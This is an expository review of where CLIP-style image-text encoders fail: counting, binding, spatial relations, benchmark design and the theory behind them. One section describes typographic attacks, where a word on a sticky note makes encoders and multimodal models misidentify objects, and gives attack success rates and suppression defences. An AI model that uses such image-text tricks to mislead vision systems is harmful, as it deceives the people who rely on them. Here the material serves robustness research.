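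A low score on matching images with captions doesn't prove that the image vectors lack the information. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) accurately recovered the orientation of objects in the image plane from the features of CLIP and SigLIP encoders. Orientation in the image plane is a different property from the direction a rabbit faces, but the result shows that an encoder's features can be more precise than its similarity scores suggest.

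### Counting

Count is one of the nine patterns, and researchers have also studied it on its own. In the best-known experiment, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss and colleagues built CountBench, a set of 540 images that each show two to ten objects of one kind. The encoder receives nine captions for each image, identical except for the number, and its answer is the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

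Researchers have also fine-tuned CLIP to count. If a training image's caption mentioned three dogs, for example, they made a false caption with a different number and added a loss term that rewarded the model for rating the true caption as more similar to the image. According to *SITUATE* (2026), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training models to count, this raised CLIP's accuracy on CountBench from 33% to 50%, but its answers were still off by one on average.

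CLIP's vectors vary with the number of objects in an image, but not reliably enough to count even a few. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which CLIP's predicted counts clustered around a few common numbers, whatever the objects were. A search for seven cups could therefore favour photos showing a more common number of cups.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that models count small numbers better than large ones, which matches how often those numbers appear in captions. People captioning a photo readily write "two dogs", but for a larger number they tend to write "a group of dogs" or "several dogs", so the encoder can't learn the difference between eight dogs and eleven from such captions.

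Newer encoders do somewhat better on the small MMVP-VLM test. SigLIP 2 got four of the 15 counting pairs right at low resolution and six at high resolution, and the retrained SigLIP got nine. But these pairs often require only a choice between one and two, which is easier than choosing among nine numbers.

Systems that can reason in text about an image also miscount objects. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested multimodal language models on pictures of simple geometric shapes, which have no clutter and little ambiguity about what counts as an object. Even the best model had only modest accuracy overall. The models counted reliably when a picture contained one kind of shape, but made many more errors when it contained several.

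*CountVideoBench*, published in October 2026, extends the question to video. It argues that video-language models inherit the limitation "by construction", because their image encoders were trained on captions that contain almost no information about number. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The results on single shapes suggest that a model can count in easy cases even with such an encoder. Errors on mixed shapes could also arise in the language model, for example if it does not keep track of which shapes to count.

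### Written words that override objects

Some failures happen because one detail affects the image's vector too much. If someone sticks a note reading "taxi" next to a clock, CLIP may classify the photo as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack, although an ordinary label or shop sign can cause the same error by accident.

The effect became widely known through *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh and colleagues (2021), which studied individual units in CLIP's image encoder. Some units responded to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to a photo of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". The team reasoned that writing could therefore activate a unit in place of the object. When they put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.7% to "iPod".

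That probability makes the effect look larger than it is in the vectors. The trained CLIP model multiplies similarities by 100, so a lead of about 0.07 in similarity over the apple caption is enough to produce that probability. A much smaller lead would still produce the wrong class.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The 1,162 photos cover 660 objects and 206 words. For each photo, the researchers made a clean version by painting over the writing in the note's colour, and a synthetic version by adding the same word back in a printed font. Since the scene stays the same, any change in accuracy between the versions comes from the word.

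They tested 99 encoders, which chose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwritten words and 36 with printed ones. The team also tested multimodal language models by asking them to choose between the same two answers. These are some of the results for handwritten words:

| Model | Clean note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
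| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 99.7% | 84.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
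| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's encoders chose the word more often than the object, so they did worse than the 50% that guessing gives with two possible answers. The test favours the attack because the misleading word is always one of the options. A note that says "taxi" may do less harm if the classifier has no "taxi" class.

An encoder can be strongly affected by writing in an image and still do badly on the text pattern of MMVP-VLM, because the tasks are different. The word "taxi" on a sticky note only has to move the vector towards the general meaning of taxi, while the text pairs require the encoder to distinguish nearly identical wording, such as "Happy Easter" with and without an exclamation mark.

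#### Which encoders are most vulnerable

Encoder size had no consistent effect on vulnerability in Westerhoff and colleagues' results. Larger notes caused more errors, and SigLIP models usually did better than CLIP models. Among CLIP models trained on the same LAION data, those that cut the image into smaller squares tended to be more vulnerable.

Training data made a large difference. A mid-sized CLIP model trained on an unfiltered web collection called CommonPool kept 88.7% accuracy with the misleading words. The same architecture kept 71.2% when trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filtering passes the weakness on to the new model. If CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions, the filtered data would teach the new encoder to rely on writing too.

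Some of the most robust encoders may resist misleading words only because they recognize text poorly. Several small models trained on relatively little data lost no accuracy, but they got only 73% to 90% of the clean photos right. More training sometimes increased the vulnerability. One architecture scored 80.1% on photos with misleading words after training on about 1 billion samples from the DataComp collection, and 68.4% after 13 billion samples from a larger version of it. The larger version also contains different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of training.

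#### What happens in multimodal language models

All the LLaVA models in the study use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder, which scores 33.9% on its own. LLaVA scores 58.4% with a small language model and 84.9% with a large one. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify many of the objects it misidentifies by similarity score.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the weakness carries over from the encoder and that a larger language model can partly compensate. But at least some errors in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 must come from how the language model uses the image. This version shares a SigLIP encoder with the 27-billion-parameter version, and encoders of that type did fairly well when tested alone. Yet it scores only 52.0% in their tests, compared with 81.7% for the larger version.

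A direct test also failed to show that a better encoder solves the problem. When tested alone, an encoder called CLIPA loses 25 points to misleading words, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. Yet a version of LLaVA trained with CLIPA did no better on the attacked photos than the original, possibly because CLIPA's robustness lies mostly in its pooled vector, while LLaVA receives the patch tokens, where the written word may still be prominent. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt didn't help either.

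More recent work shows that changing the encoder can help if the change targets the parts that process writing. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, earlier research traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and these heads move information about written words into the class token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) intervened on components of this kind without retraining, which made object classification more robust. With the modified encoders, several multimodal language models also answered substantially more questions correctly when images contained misleading text.

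Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested a similar method on five CLIP variants and four sets of attacked images. It improved results by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. But classifying ordinary images rarely requires reading, so that accuracy doesn't measure how well the modified encoder would find a street sign or a product by the words printed on it.

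## Can CLIP tell apart scenes whose parts are the same but arranged differently?

A caption can name everything in a picture correctly and still be false. "A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" name the same objects and colours and differ only in which colour goes with which object. Researchers use the term binding for keeping track of which property or role belongs to which object. Spatial relations also require binding, since "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog" use the same words for different scenes.

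Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues argued in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) that CLIP and similar models treat a caption much like a bag of words, which records the words that occur but not their order. When they shuffled the words in captions from COCO and Flickr30k, another photo collection, most of the models still found the right photos almost as often as before. An ordinary search test therefore hardly reveals the problem, because the words alone are usually enough to identify the photo.

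The claim that CLIP treats captions as bags of words is better understood to mean that rearranging a caption barely changes its score against an image. A true bag-of-words encoder would give both captions about the car and the dog the same vector, but the probes described above can recover binding from CLIP's text vectors.

### Why a lemon can be purple

Given a picture of a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP scores "purple lemon" higher than "yellow lemon". *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) calls this concept association bias. The word "lemon" already partly stands for yellow, so adding "yellow" improves the match little, while adding "purple" helps the caption match the eggplant too.

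A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the image vector has four entries, one each for lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple, and all four are 1 because all four things are in the picture. Each word in a caption adds 1 to its own entry and 0.5 to the entry of whatever usually goes with it:

| | Lemon | Yellow | Eggplant | Purple | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
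| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| "yellow lemon" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "purple lemon" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |

Without the associations, the toy model would be a pure bag of words, and both captions would score 0.71. The associations turn this tie into a consistent error. Without the eggplant in the picture, "yellow lemon" scores 1 and "purple lemon" scores 0.67, so the model chooses the right caption for a single object.

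*When are Lemons Purple?* found the bias for parts of objects as well as colours, especially in models trained with a contrastive loss.

### Winoground and the one-in-six chance level

In *Winoground* (2022), Thrush, Jiang and colleagues presented 400 examples, each with two photos and two captions. The two captions in each example use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching pictures.

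A model gets three scores. An example counts toward the text score if the model picks the right caption for each photo, toward the image score if it picks the right photo for each caption, and toward the group score only if it does both.

Guessing gives 25% on each of the text and image scores. To pass on the group score, the model must rank the similarities of both right pairings in an example above those of both wrong ones. There are six ways to choose two pairings out of four, and with random similarities each is equally likely to come out on top. Only one of the six is correct, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. This is higher than 1/16, the product of the two 25% chances, because the text and image scores depend on the same four similarities.

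CLIP got 30.8% on the text score, 10.5% on the image score and 8.0% on the group score. Crowd workers got 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5% on the same three scores. The best group score of any model tested was 14.5%.

As on MMVP-VLM, a model can score below chance by picking the same image for both captions. These invented similarities give an example:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 0.31 | 0.30 |
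| Photo B | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Each photo is closer to its own caption than to the other, so the model passes on the text score. But photo A is the closer match for both captions, so the model fails on the image and group scores. When both photos came from the same series, with the same people and background, CLIP's image score was zero. Thrush and colleagues think such results suggest that the models choose the same photo whatever the caption.

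A model can therefore get a low group score even if its similarities contain some information about the arrangement. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) adds the similarities of the two correct pairings and compares the total with that of the two wrong ones. In the example above, 0.57 beats 0.55, so the model passes. A SigLIP model that got 10.25% on Winoground's group score got 67% by this measure, for which chance is 50%. However, the measure applies only when each caption is known to belong to exactly one of two images. That isn't the case when a search engine compares one query with millions of photos, so the group score is the better guide to how it would perform.

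Winoground also tests more than binding. According to an analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. CLIP did best, with a text score of 81%, on 26 examples with caption pairs such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". The captions in each pair use slightly different words, so even a bag-of-words model could tell them apart.

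### Passing a test without the image

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted a test with more than 400 examples, so they built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has over 50,000. In most of them, the model is given one image and chooses between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62% when the captions swapped the properties of two objects. When they swapped the two objects in a relation, it averaged 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. In the word-order part, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so guessing gives 20%. The models tested showed little preference for the original.

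But a reader can reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues gave the captions from ARO and similar tests to two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. By always choosing the caption with the higher rating, these models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine out of ten tasks.

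SugarCrepe is a replacement benchmark with 7,512 pairs of captions for COCO photos. ChatGPT wrote each false caption by replacing, swapping or adding something in the true one, with instructions to keep it sensible and fluent. People removed any false captions that were actually true. The team then balanced the pairs so that the plausibility model would favour true and false captions equally often. For example, if it favoured the true caption by a certain amount in 300 pairs and the false one by the same amount in 100, they would keep 100 of each. They balanced grammar in the same way, and both models, which don't see the photos, fell to about 50%, the chance level.

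On SugarCrepe, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 picked the true caption 94% of the time when the false one named a different object, but only 60% when the false one swapped two objects and 62% when it swapped two properties. People scored at least 99% on these swaps. Fine-tuning CLIP with swapped captions as hard negatives also helped less on SugarCrepe than on earlier tests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 69% to 94% on swaps made by the older methods, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

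The balancing removed only the clues that those two models could detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a language model on web captions and then on COCO captions, without any images. It got 82.3% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Many answers can be guessed from length alone, because a false caption made by adding something to the true one is longer, and a language model usually assigns a lower probability to longer text. On those pairs, picking the more probable caption was right at least 92% of the time.

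CLIP apparently makes little use of these clues on SugarCrepe, since it did clearly worse than the blind model on swaps. But improvements on the benchmark are hard to interpret, because an encoder could gain points by learning what a normal caption looks like. Udandarao and colleagues recommend group scoring with two images and two captions, which a blind model can't pass because it would choose the same caption for both images.

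### On, under, left and right

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs for *What's "up" with vision-language models?* to control for the language clues. Their dataset, What's Up, has 820 photos in sets of four. One set shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. For each photo, the model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each position occurs equally often, so knowing that mugs usually stand on tables doesn't help overall.

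Guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's smaller CLIP got 31.0% and the larger one 26.1%, while human experts got all 100 in a sample right. For comparison, Kamath and colleagues digitally recoloured 25 of the objects in red, yellow, green and blue and asked for the colour. The CLIP-based models they tried were right every time. Each photo had only one recoloured object, so the task didn't require binding, as when the toy model saw a lemon on its own.

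*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) later broke down the smaller CLIP's errors by preposition. When the only options were "left of" and "right of", the model was correct for 91% of the photos with the object on the left and 11% of those with it on the right, so it chose "left of" about nine times out of ten wherever the object was. It was correct for 92% of the objects on something and 22% of those under something.

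### CompoSET: one change at a time

The two photos in a Winoground pair usually differ in far more than arrangement, because the experts found a separate picture for each caption. One might show a greenhouse and the other a studio. Delisle and Perona measured the share of pixels that differ between the two images in a pair. The average is about 97% across Winoground and four other tests that use separate pictures. It is 11% in What's Up, but those photos show only two objects and a few spatial relations.

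CompoSET has 1,776 image pairs, drawn from 80 base scenes with about 22 edited versions each. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average. For example, one scene has a red metal tin on a cart in a sculpture garden, and in an edited version the tin is blue. The 16 kinds of edit include changes to an object's colour, material, number or position, and swaps between two objects. Each pair has short, medium and long captions, and the longer ones add context without changing the phrase that describes the edit.

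All the images are synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a multimodal language model, wrote the scene descriptions, the list of edits and the captions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew each scene and then redrew it with a single change. One of the two researchers checked all 2,287 attempts and rejected 511, for example because an unrelated object had moved. In a later audit of 300 pairs, two had an unintended change.

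Scoring works as in Winoground, with four similarities per pair and a chance level of one in six (16.7%). Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all of them scored below chance. OpenAI's smallest CLIP scored lowest, at 4.4%, and a large SigLIP 2 scored highest, at 13.9% (95% confidence interval 12.4% to 15.5%). Most encoders scored two or three points lower on the long captions than on the short ones. The long captions fit within CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so truncation didn't cause the drop.

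The results vary greatly with the kind of edit. The table shows group scores for three of the encoders. DreamLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on about 30 million images with detailed machine-written captions.

| Edit | CLIP, smallest | SigLIP 2, large | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one object's colour | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Swap the colours of two objects | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Change what someone is doing | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
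| Replace an object | 5.9% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Change the number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Remove an object | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Move an object | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Swap the positions of two objects | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| All edits | 4.4% | 13.9% | 13.7% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence on binding. When one tin turns from red to blue, an encoder only has to detect that blue has appeared and red has gone, but this doesn't work when a red tin and a blue bottle exchange colours, because both colours are present before and after. All 22 encoders scored above chance on single colour changes, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less on colour swaps. The swaps alter two objects instead of one, so the size of the visible change is unlikely to explain the difference.

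Scores far below chance don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment". An encoder can also fail every pair by giving one caption a slightly higher score for both images, without favouring the wrong match overall. What's Up shows this pattern, with "left of" scoring highest almost regardless of the photo. The differences between choosing captions and choosing images also fit this explanation. On Winoground, CLIP was better at choosing captions. On CompoSET, all 22 encoders were better at choosing images, as expected when the images are so similar that neither scores much higher than the other regardless of the caption.

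The overall score also mixes failures of binding with failures to detect visual details. CompoSET scenes contain about 21 detectable objects on average, compared with five in Winoground, and the edited object can be small. A low score for removing an object or changing a transparent vase to an opaque one may mean only that the edit barely changes the image vector. Repeating the test on enlarged crops around the edited objects would help separate the two problems.

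Delisle and Perona used a different test for generative models, which can process an image and a caption together. On 200 of the pairs, they asked three commercial models to choose between two captions or two images, then repeated each question with the options reversed. The group scores were 42.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reversing the order was necessary because Gemini chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second.

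Three open models were scored by the probability they assigned to each caption given the image, and their group scores were between 0.5% and 2.5%. Qwen2-VL picked the right captions for 36.5% of the pairs but the right images for only 0.5%, partly because caption probabilities are hard to compare across images.

None of these figures is directly comparable with the encoders' scores. The chance level also differs, since four independent coin-toss guesses would all be right one time in 16. Sonnet may have had an advantage because it wrote the captions. Still, its result shows that a model can detect many of the edits from the images.

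### How much of the reported progress survives

Delisle and Perona conclude that recent progress by dual encoders on this kind of task is "likely an artifact of benchmark design". The large SigLIP 2 scores 84.3% on SugarCrepe, but 49.5% on BiVLC, which adds generated images for the false captions, and 39.7% on ColorSwap, which pairs generated images with captions that swap colours. Chance on BiVLC and ColorSwap is one in six.

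This is partly right. All 22 encoders also score below chance on Winoground and What's Up, so there is no success on those benchmarks to explain. The What's Up photos are real, so synthetic images can't be the whole reason for the failures on spatial relations. The contrast is sharpest with ColorSwap, where SigLIP 2 scores 39.7%, compared with 3.5% on CompoSET's colour swaps. Unrelated differences between ColorSwap's images may have helped it, but CompoSET's scenes are also more crowded, and the results don't show how much each factor matters.

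The newest encoders score three times as high on CompoSET as the smallest CLIP. SigLIP 2 is much better at detecting a changed action or a replaced object, and those gains remain when the rest of the scene stays fixed. The ability to tell which property or position belongs to which object hasn't improved much.

Two results may show some progress on binding. NegCLIP gets 7.0% on CompoSET, while the CLIP model from which it was fine-tuned gets 4.4%. Delisle and Perona see no benefit from NegCLIP's training on altered captions, but they compare it with a LAION model that gets 7.8% and cuts images into smaller squares. DreamLIP stands out more, with 18.6% on colour swaps, and Delisle and Perona suggest that its detailed training captions helped. But the confidence interval is 14.3% to 22.9%, so even this score can't be distinguished from chance.

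## Why does contrastive training leave these gaps, and does scale close them?

During training, CLIP picks the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch. Suppose the image shows a red car and a blue dog. The other captions might describe a wedding or a bowl of soup, but hardly ever a blue car and a red dog, so an encoder that registers only the words "red", "car", "blue" and "dog" will pick the right caption nearly every time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave this explanation for their bag-of-words results in 2022. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) calculates how much an encoder can gain by also registering which colour belongs to which object.

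### How little binding improves the loss

Lo simplifies the contrastive loss so that each image has one wrong caption at a time. Let $S(I,c)$ be the score of image *I* with caption *c*, which for CLIP is the cosine similarity multiplied by 1/τ. If *c* is the right caption and $c^-$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-[S(I,c)-S(I,c^-)]}\right)$$

Equal scores give a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and the loss approaches 0 as the right caption pulls ahead. Lo compares a scorer *S* with a version $\bar S$ that can't bind, because it gives every caption the average score of all captions with the same objects and attributes. The theorem limits how much worse the second one can be:

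$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\le(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

- π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps of the right one.
- $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the share that contain the same objects and attributes by chance.
- Δ is the smallest lead that the right caption has over any caption with different contents.
- *R* is the largest difference in score between captions with the same contents.

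The proof treats the two kinds of wrong caption separately. On a swap, $\bar S$ gives both captions the same score and has a loss of 0.69. Loss can't go below 0, so a scorer that captures binding can reduce it by at most 0.69. On any other wrong caption, averaging moves each of the two scores by at most *R*, so the right caption still scores higher by at least Δ − 2*R*, and the loss stays below the small exponential term.

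If one in 10,000 wrong captions is a swap and none match by chance, correct binding can lower the loss by at most 0.0001 × 0.693, or about 0.00007, plus the exponential term. Even getting every binding backwards raises the loss only slightly. Lo shows that the increase is about π, the share of wrong captions that are swaps, times the average lead of the right caption over its swap, so a lead of 2 would add 0.0002.

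The proof doesn't depend on word order, so the same reasoning applies to captions that differ only in a number, a "not", or "left" versus "right". In each case, π is the share of incorrect captions that differ from the correct one only in that respect. The theorem therefore helps explain most of the blind spots described so far, not only binding.

The figure of 0.00007 doesn't apply to CLIP's own training, where each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions at once. If one in 10,000 were a swap, a batch would contain about three swaps of each caption, and an encoder that ignored binding would have a loss above 1. Lo leaves open the case with many wrong captions. The argument still works if swaps are much rarer, as they surely are on the web. If one caption in a billion were the swap of a given caption, only about one batch in 30,000 would contain it, and accounting for binding would reduce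 the loss by about 0.00002 per image.

The exponential term can also be larger than the main one. At CLIP's maximum multiplier of 100, it falls below 0.00007 only if Δ − 2*R* is at least about 0.1 in cosine similarity. Lo argues that real text encoders keep *R* small because they place swapped captions close together. But the distance he measures, about 0.24 for the smallest CLIP, guarantees only that *R* is at most 0.24 in cosine similarity, which is too loose to show whether *R* is small enough to keep the exponential term small.

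The theorem also doesn't establish that training produces an encoder without binding. With unlimited capacity, the scorer with the lowest loss does bind, but binding lowers the loss so little that other influences, such as limited capacity or stopping early, can outweigh it. Lo leaves open which solution training finds. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove that, for an idealised loss with infinite data, a text encoder that gives a caption and a rearrangement of it the same vector can reach the same optimum as one that separates them. This resembles Lo's case where swaps never occur and binding doesn't lower the loss.

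### Is the failure unavoidable?

Better data could strengthen a weak incentive, but Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that this wouldn't be enough, because no CLIP-style space can represent content correctly and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation. They set aside how encoders are trained and ask whether any arrangement of unit vectors could meet a list of conditions.

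Their argument starts with content. An image of a car and a dog should be close to the images of each and far from those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best and find that it is the car vector plus the dog vector, scaled to length 1. They then consider colour. An image of a red car should stay close to images of other cars, but it should be closer to the word "red" than an image of a black car is. They therefore write it as mostly the car vector plus some of the vector for "red". With weights of 0.9 and 0.44, chosen here for illustration, the two scenes become

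$$\begin{aligned}\text{red car, blue dog}&=(0.9\,\text{car}+0.44\,\text{red})+(0.9\,\text{dog}+0.44\,\text{blue})\\ \text{blue car, red dog}&=(0.9\,\text{car}+0.44\,\text{blue})+(0.9\,\text{dog}+0.44\,\text{red})\end{aligned}$$

The totals are the same, so the space can't distinguish the scenes.

Both steps rely on more than the conditions require. The condition on content requires only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones, and many vectors besides the sum satisfy it. The vector for a red car could also have a part that belongs only to red cars. Kang and colleagues do test an extra part, but they make it random noise and find that the similarity of the two scenes stays close to 1. Their condition for binding requires only that this similarity be less than 1.

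#### A code that binds

Lo gives an explicit way to bind, using an old idea from research on representing structures as vectors. Each object and each colour gets a vector of 1s and −1s, and the code multiplies them entry by entry instead of adding them. Four entries are enough to show the effect:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| car | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| dog | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| red | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| blue | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
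| red car + blue dog, multiplied within each pair | (0, 2, 0, −2) |
| blue car + red dog, multiplied within each pair | (0, −2, 0, −2) |
| car + red + dog + blue, only added | (2, 0, 2, 0) in both cases |

The two multiplied codes are at right angles, so they are easy to tell apart. With long random vectors, a scene of *k* objects and its swapped version have a similarity of about 1 − 2/*k*, which is 0 for two objects and 0.5 for four.

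With long random vectors, this code puts "red car" nearly at right angles to "car", so it can't show which objects are in the picture. Adding the plain object vector to each product solves that, but it halves the gap between a scene and its swap. This construction therefore has a tradeoff between content and binding, as Kang and colleagues' argument suggests, but an encoder can have some of both.

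Lo also proves that vectors with 512 entries can meet two requirements for scenes of up to 256 objects. An image must score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any different scene, which includes binding, and higher with the name of every object it shows than with the name of any object it doesn't. The proof answers Kang and colleagues on content and binding, but Lo's requirements cover only objects and their attributes, leaving out spatial relations, negation and the condition that a red car be closer to a black car than to a different object.

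#### Spatial relations and negation

The spatial argument also depends on how Kang and colleagues place the vectors. Suppose one picture shows a cup to the left of a plate, both in the left half of the frame. A second picture reverses their order but keeps them in that half, and a third keeps their order but moves them to the right half. The first picture should be somewhat similar to both of the others, since it shares the location with the second and the order with the third.

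Kang and colleagues' rule builds a picture's vector by adding the vectors of its true captions and subtracting those of its false ones. Under that rule, any change that makes the first picture more similar to the second makes it less similar to the third by the same amount. But the conditions don't require subtraction. If each picture's vector is only the sum of its true captions' vectors, the first picture becomes more similar to both.

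For negation, they conclude that "no dog" has to be the exact opposite of "dog". That would make "no dog" and "no cat" as similar as "dog" and "cat", but their conditions require the negated pair to be more similar, because both negations are true of most pictures. The conditions can also be met without exact opposites. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are at right angles, and "no dog" combines, in equal parts, the reverse of the dog vector and a direction shared by all negated captions. Its similarity is −0.71 to "dog", 0 to "cat" and 0.5 to "no cat", which meets all three negation conditions.

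Each of these counterexamples deals with only one condition, so Kang and colleagues' conditions may still be impossible to satisfy together in a single space. Lo suggests that keeping differently coloured cars close together may conflict with ranking the contents of crowded scenes.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic pictures made to teach binding, spatial relations and negation. Its accuracy on What's Up fell from 30.5% to 25.5%, about chance. One failed attempt is weak evidence that CLIP can't learn these skills, particularly since small CLIP models learned to bind almost perfectly in an experiment described below.

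### Nested phrases and paraphrases

Although Lo rejects a general impossibility, he proves narrower limits. One concerns nesting, as in "a man holding a box that contains a red ball". Suppose an encoder builds the vector of each phrase by combining the vectors of its *b* parts and scaling the result back to length 1. Each part then contributes only a share of 1/*b*, so every further level shrinks the effect of a change deep inside the phrase. After *D* levels, the difference between a caption and its swap, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, is

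$$m(D)=2\,b^{-D}$$

With two parts per phrase, the difference is 1 at one level of nesting, 0.5 at two and 0.25 at three. Vectors with a finite number of entries also overlap by chance, and a difference smaller than this noise is lost. For 512 entries, Lo's simulations use a noise level of 0.44, which allows only two levels. His general formula, which leaves out constant factors, gives about four and a half levels. The claim that the limit lies "at ordinary natural-language nesting depth" therefore depends heavily on the assumed noise level.

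Lo proves the law exactly for the ideal case without chance overlaps. The version for real vector lengths has one unproved step. Because concentrating a vector's weight in a few entries would increase the overlaps, the theorem needs a high probability that this doesn't happen to any vector as phrases are combined. Lo proves only that it doesn't happen on average. Simulations with up to 65,536 entries matched the law closely.

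More seriously, the law applies only to encoders that combine phrases in this way. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, which isn't limited to this method, and Lo lists a test on real nested captions as future work.

The other limit applies to every dual encoder. A search engine should give similar vectors to captions that say nearly the same thing, which limits how far apart the vectors for a caption and its swap can be. Lo compares both with a neutral caption such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If each has a similarity of at least 1 − δ to the neutral caption, then for any image the right caption can score at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ higher than its swap.

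Lo measured 18 text encoders on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For OpenAI's smallest CLIP, the average distance between swapped captions was 0.237. It could have been as high as 0.936 without moving either caption further from the neutral caption. All 18 models reached only 25% to 35% of their maximum distance.

### What the training captions leave out

If the geometry allows binding but the incentive to learn it is weak, different training data should help. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested this in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, using data they could control completely. Their images show handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, rotation, thickness, swelling and fractures. A caption might read "small yellow 7 and large blue 4".

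Researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch and tested whether they could pick the true caption over one with a single attribute swapped, where guessing would score 50%. The test included only cases where the model recognised the attribute on both digits, so a low score can't be explained simply by a failure to recognise the colours.

To make their synthetic data realistic, Gurung and colleagues labelled 100 image-caption pairs from the web collection CC12M. About 95% of the images showed several objects, but the captions mentioned only about 60% of the objects. Most objects had no attribute in the caption, and they set the synthetic data to an average of 0.57 attributes per object. About 90% of the images had an object that stood out. In the synthetic data, such an object is always in the centre of the image and first in the caption, a pattern they call salience bias.

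In the ideal data, every image shows two digits, every caption mentions both with an average of 3.5 attributes each, and neither digit is favoured. The team also made each property realistic in turn while keeping the rest ideal. The last column averages the results for the six attributes:

| Training data | Batch size | Vector length | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5% | 51.9% |
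| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7% | 82.8% |
| Ideal, but with salience bias | 16 | 32 | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Ideal, but with few attributes | 16 | 32 | 51.4% | 55.2% |
| Ideal, but with incomplete captions | 16 | 32 | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| Ideal, but with some single-digit images | 16 | 32 | 83.5% | 81.6% |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100.0% | 99.1% |

Either salience bias or a lack of attributes is enough to remove most of the binding. Incomplete captions matter less than the paper's summary suggests. In separate tests, binding improved as more captions mentioned both digits, but when everything else was ideal, it did no harm if only 60% of captions mentioned both, which is a realistic share.

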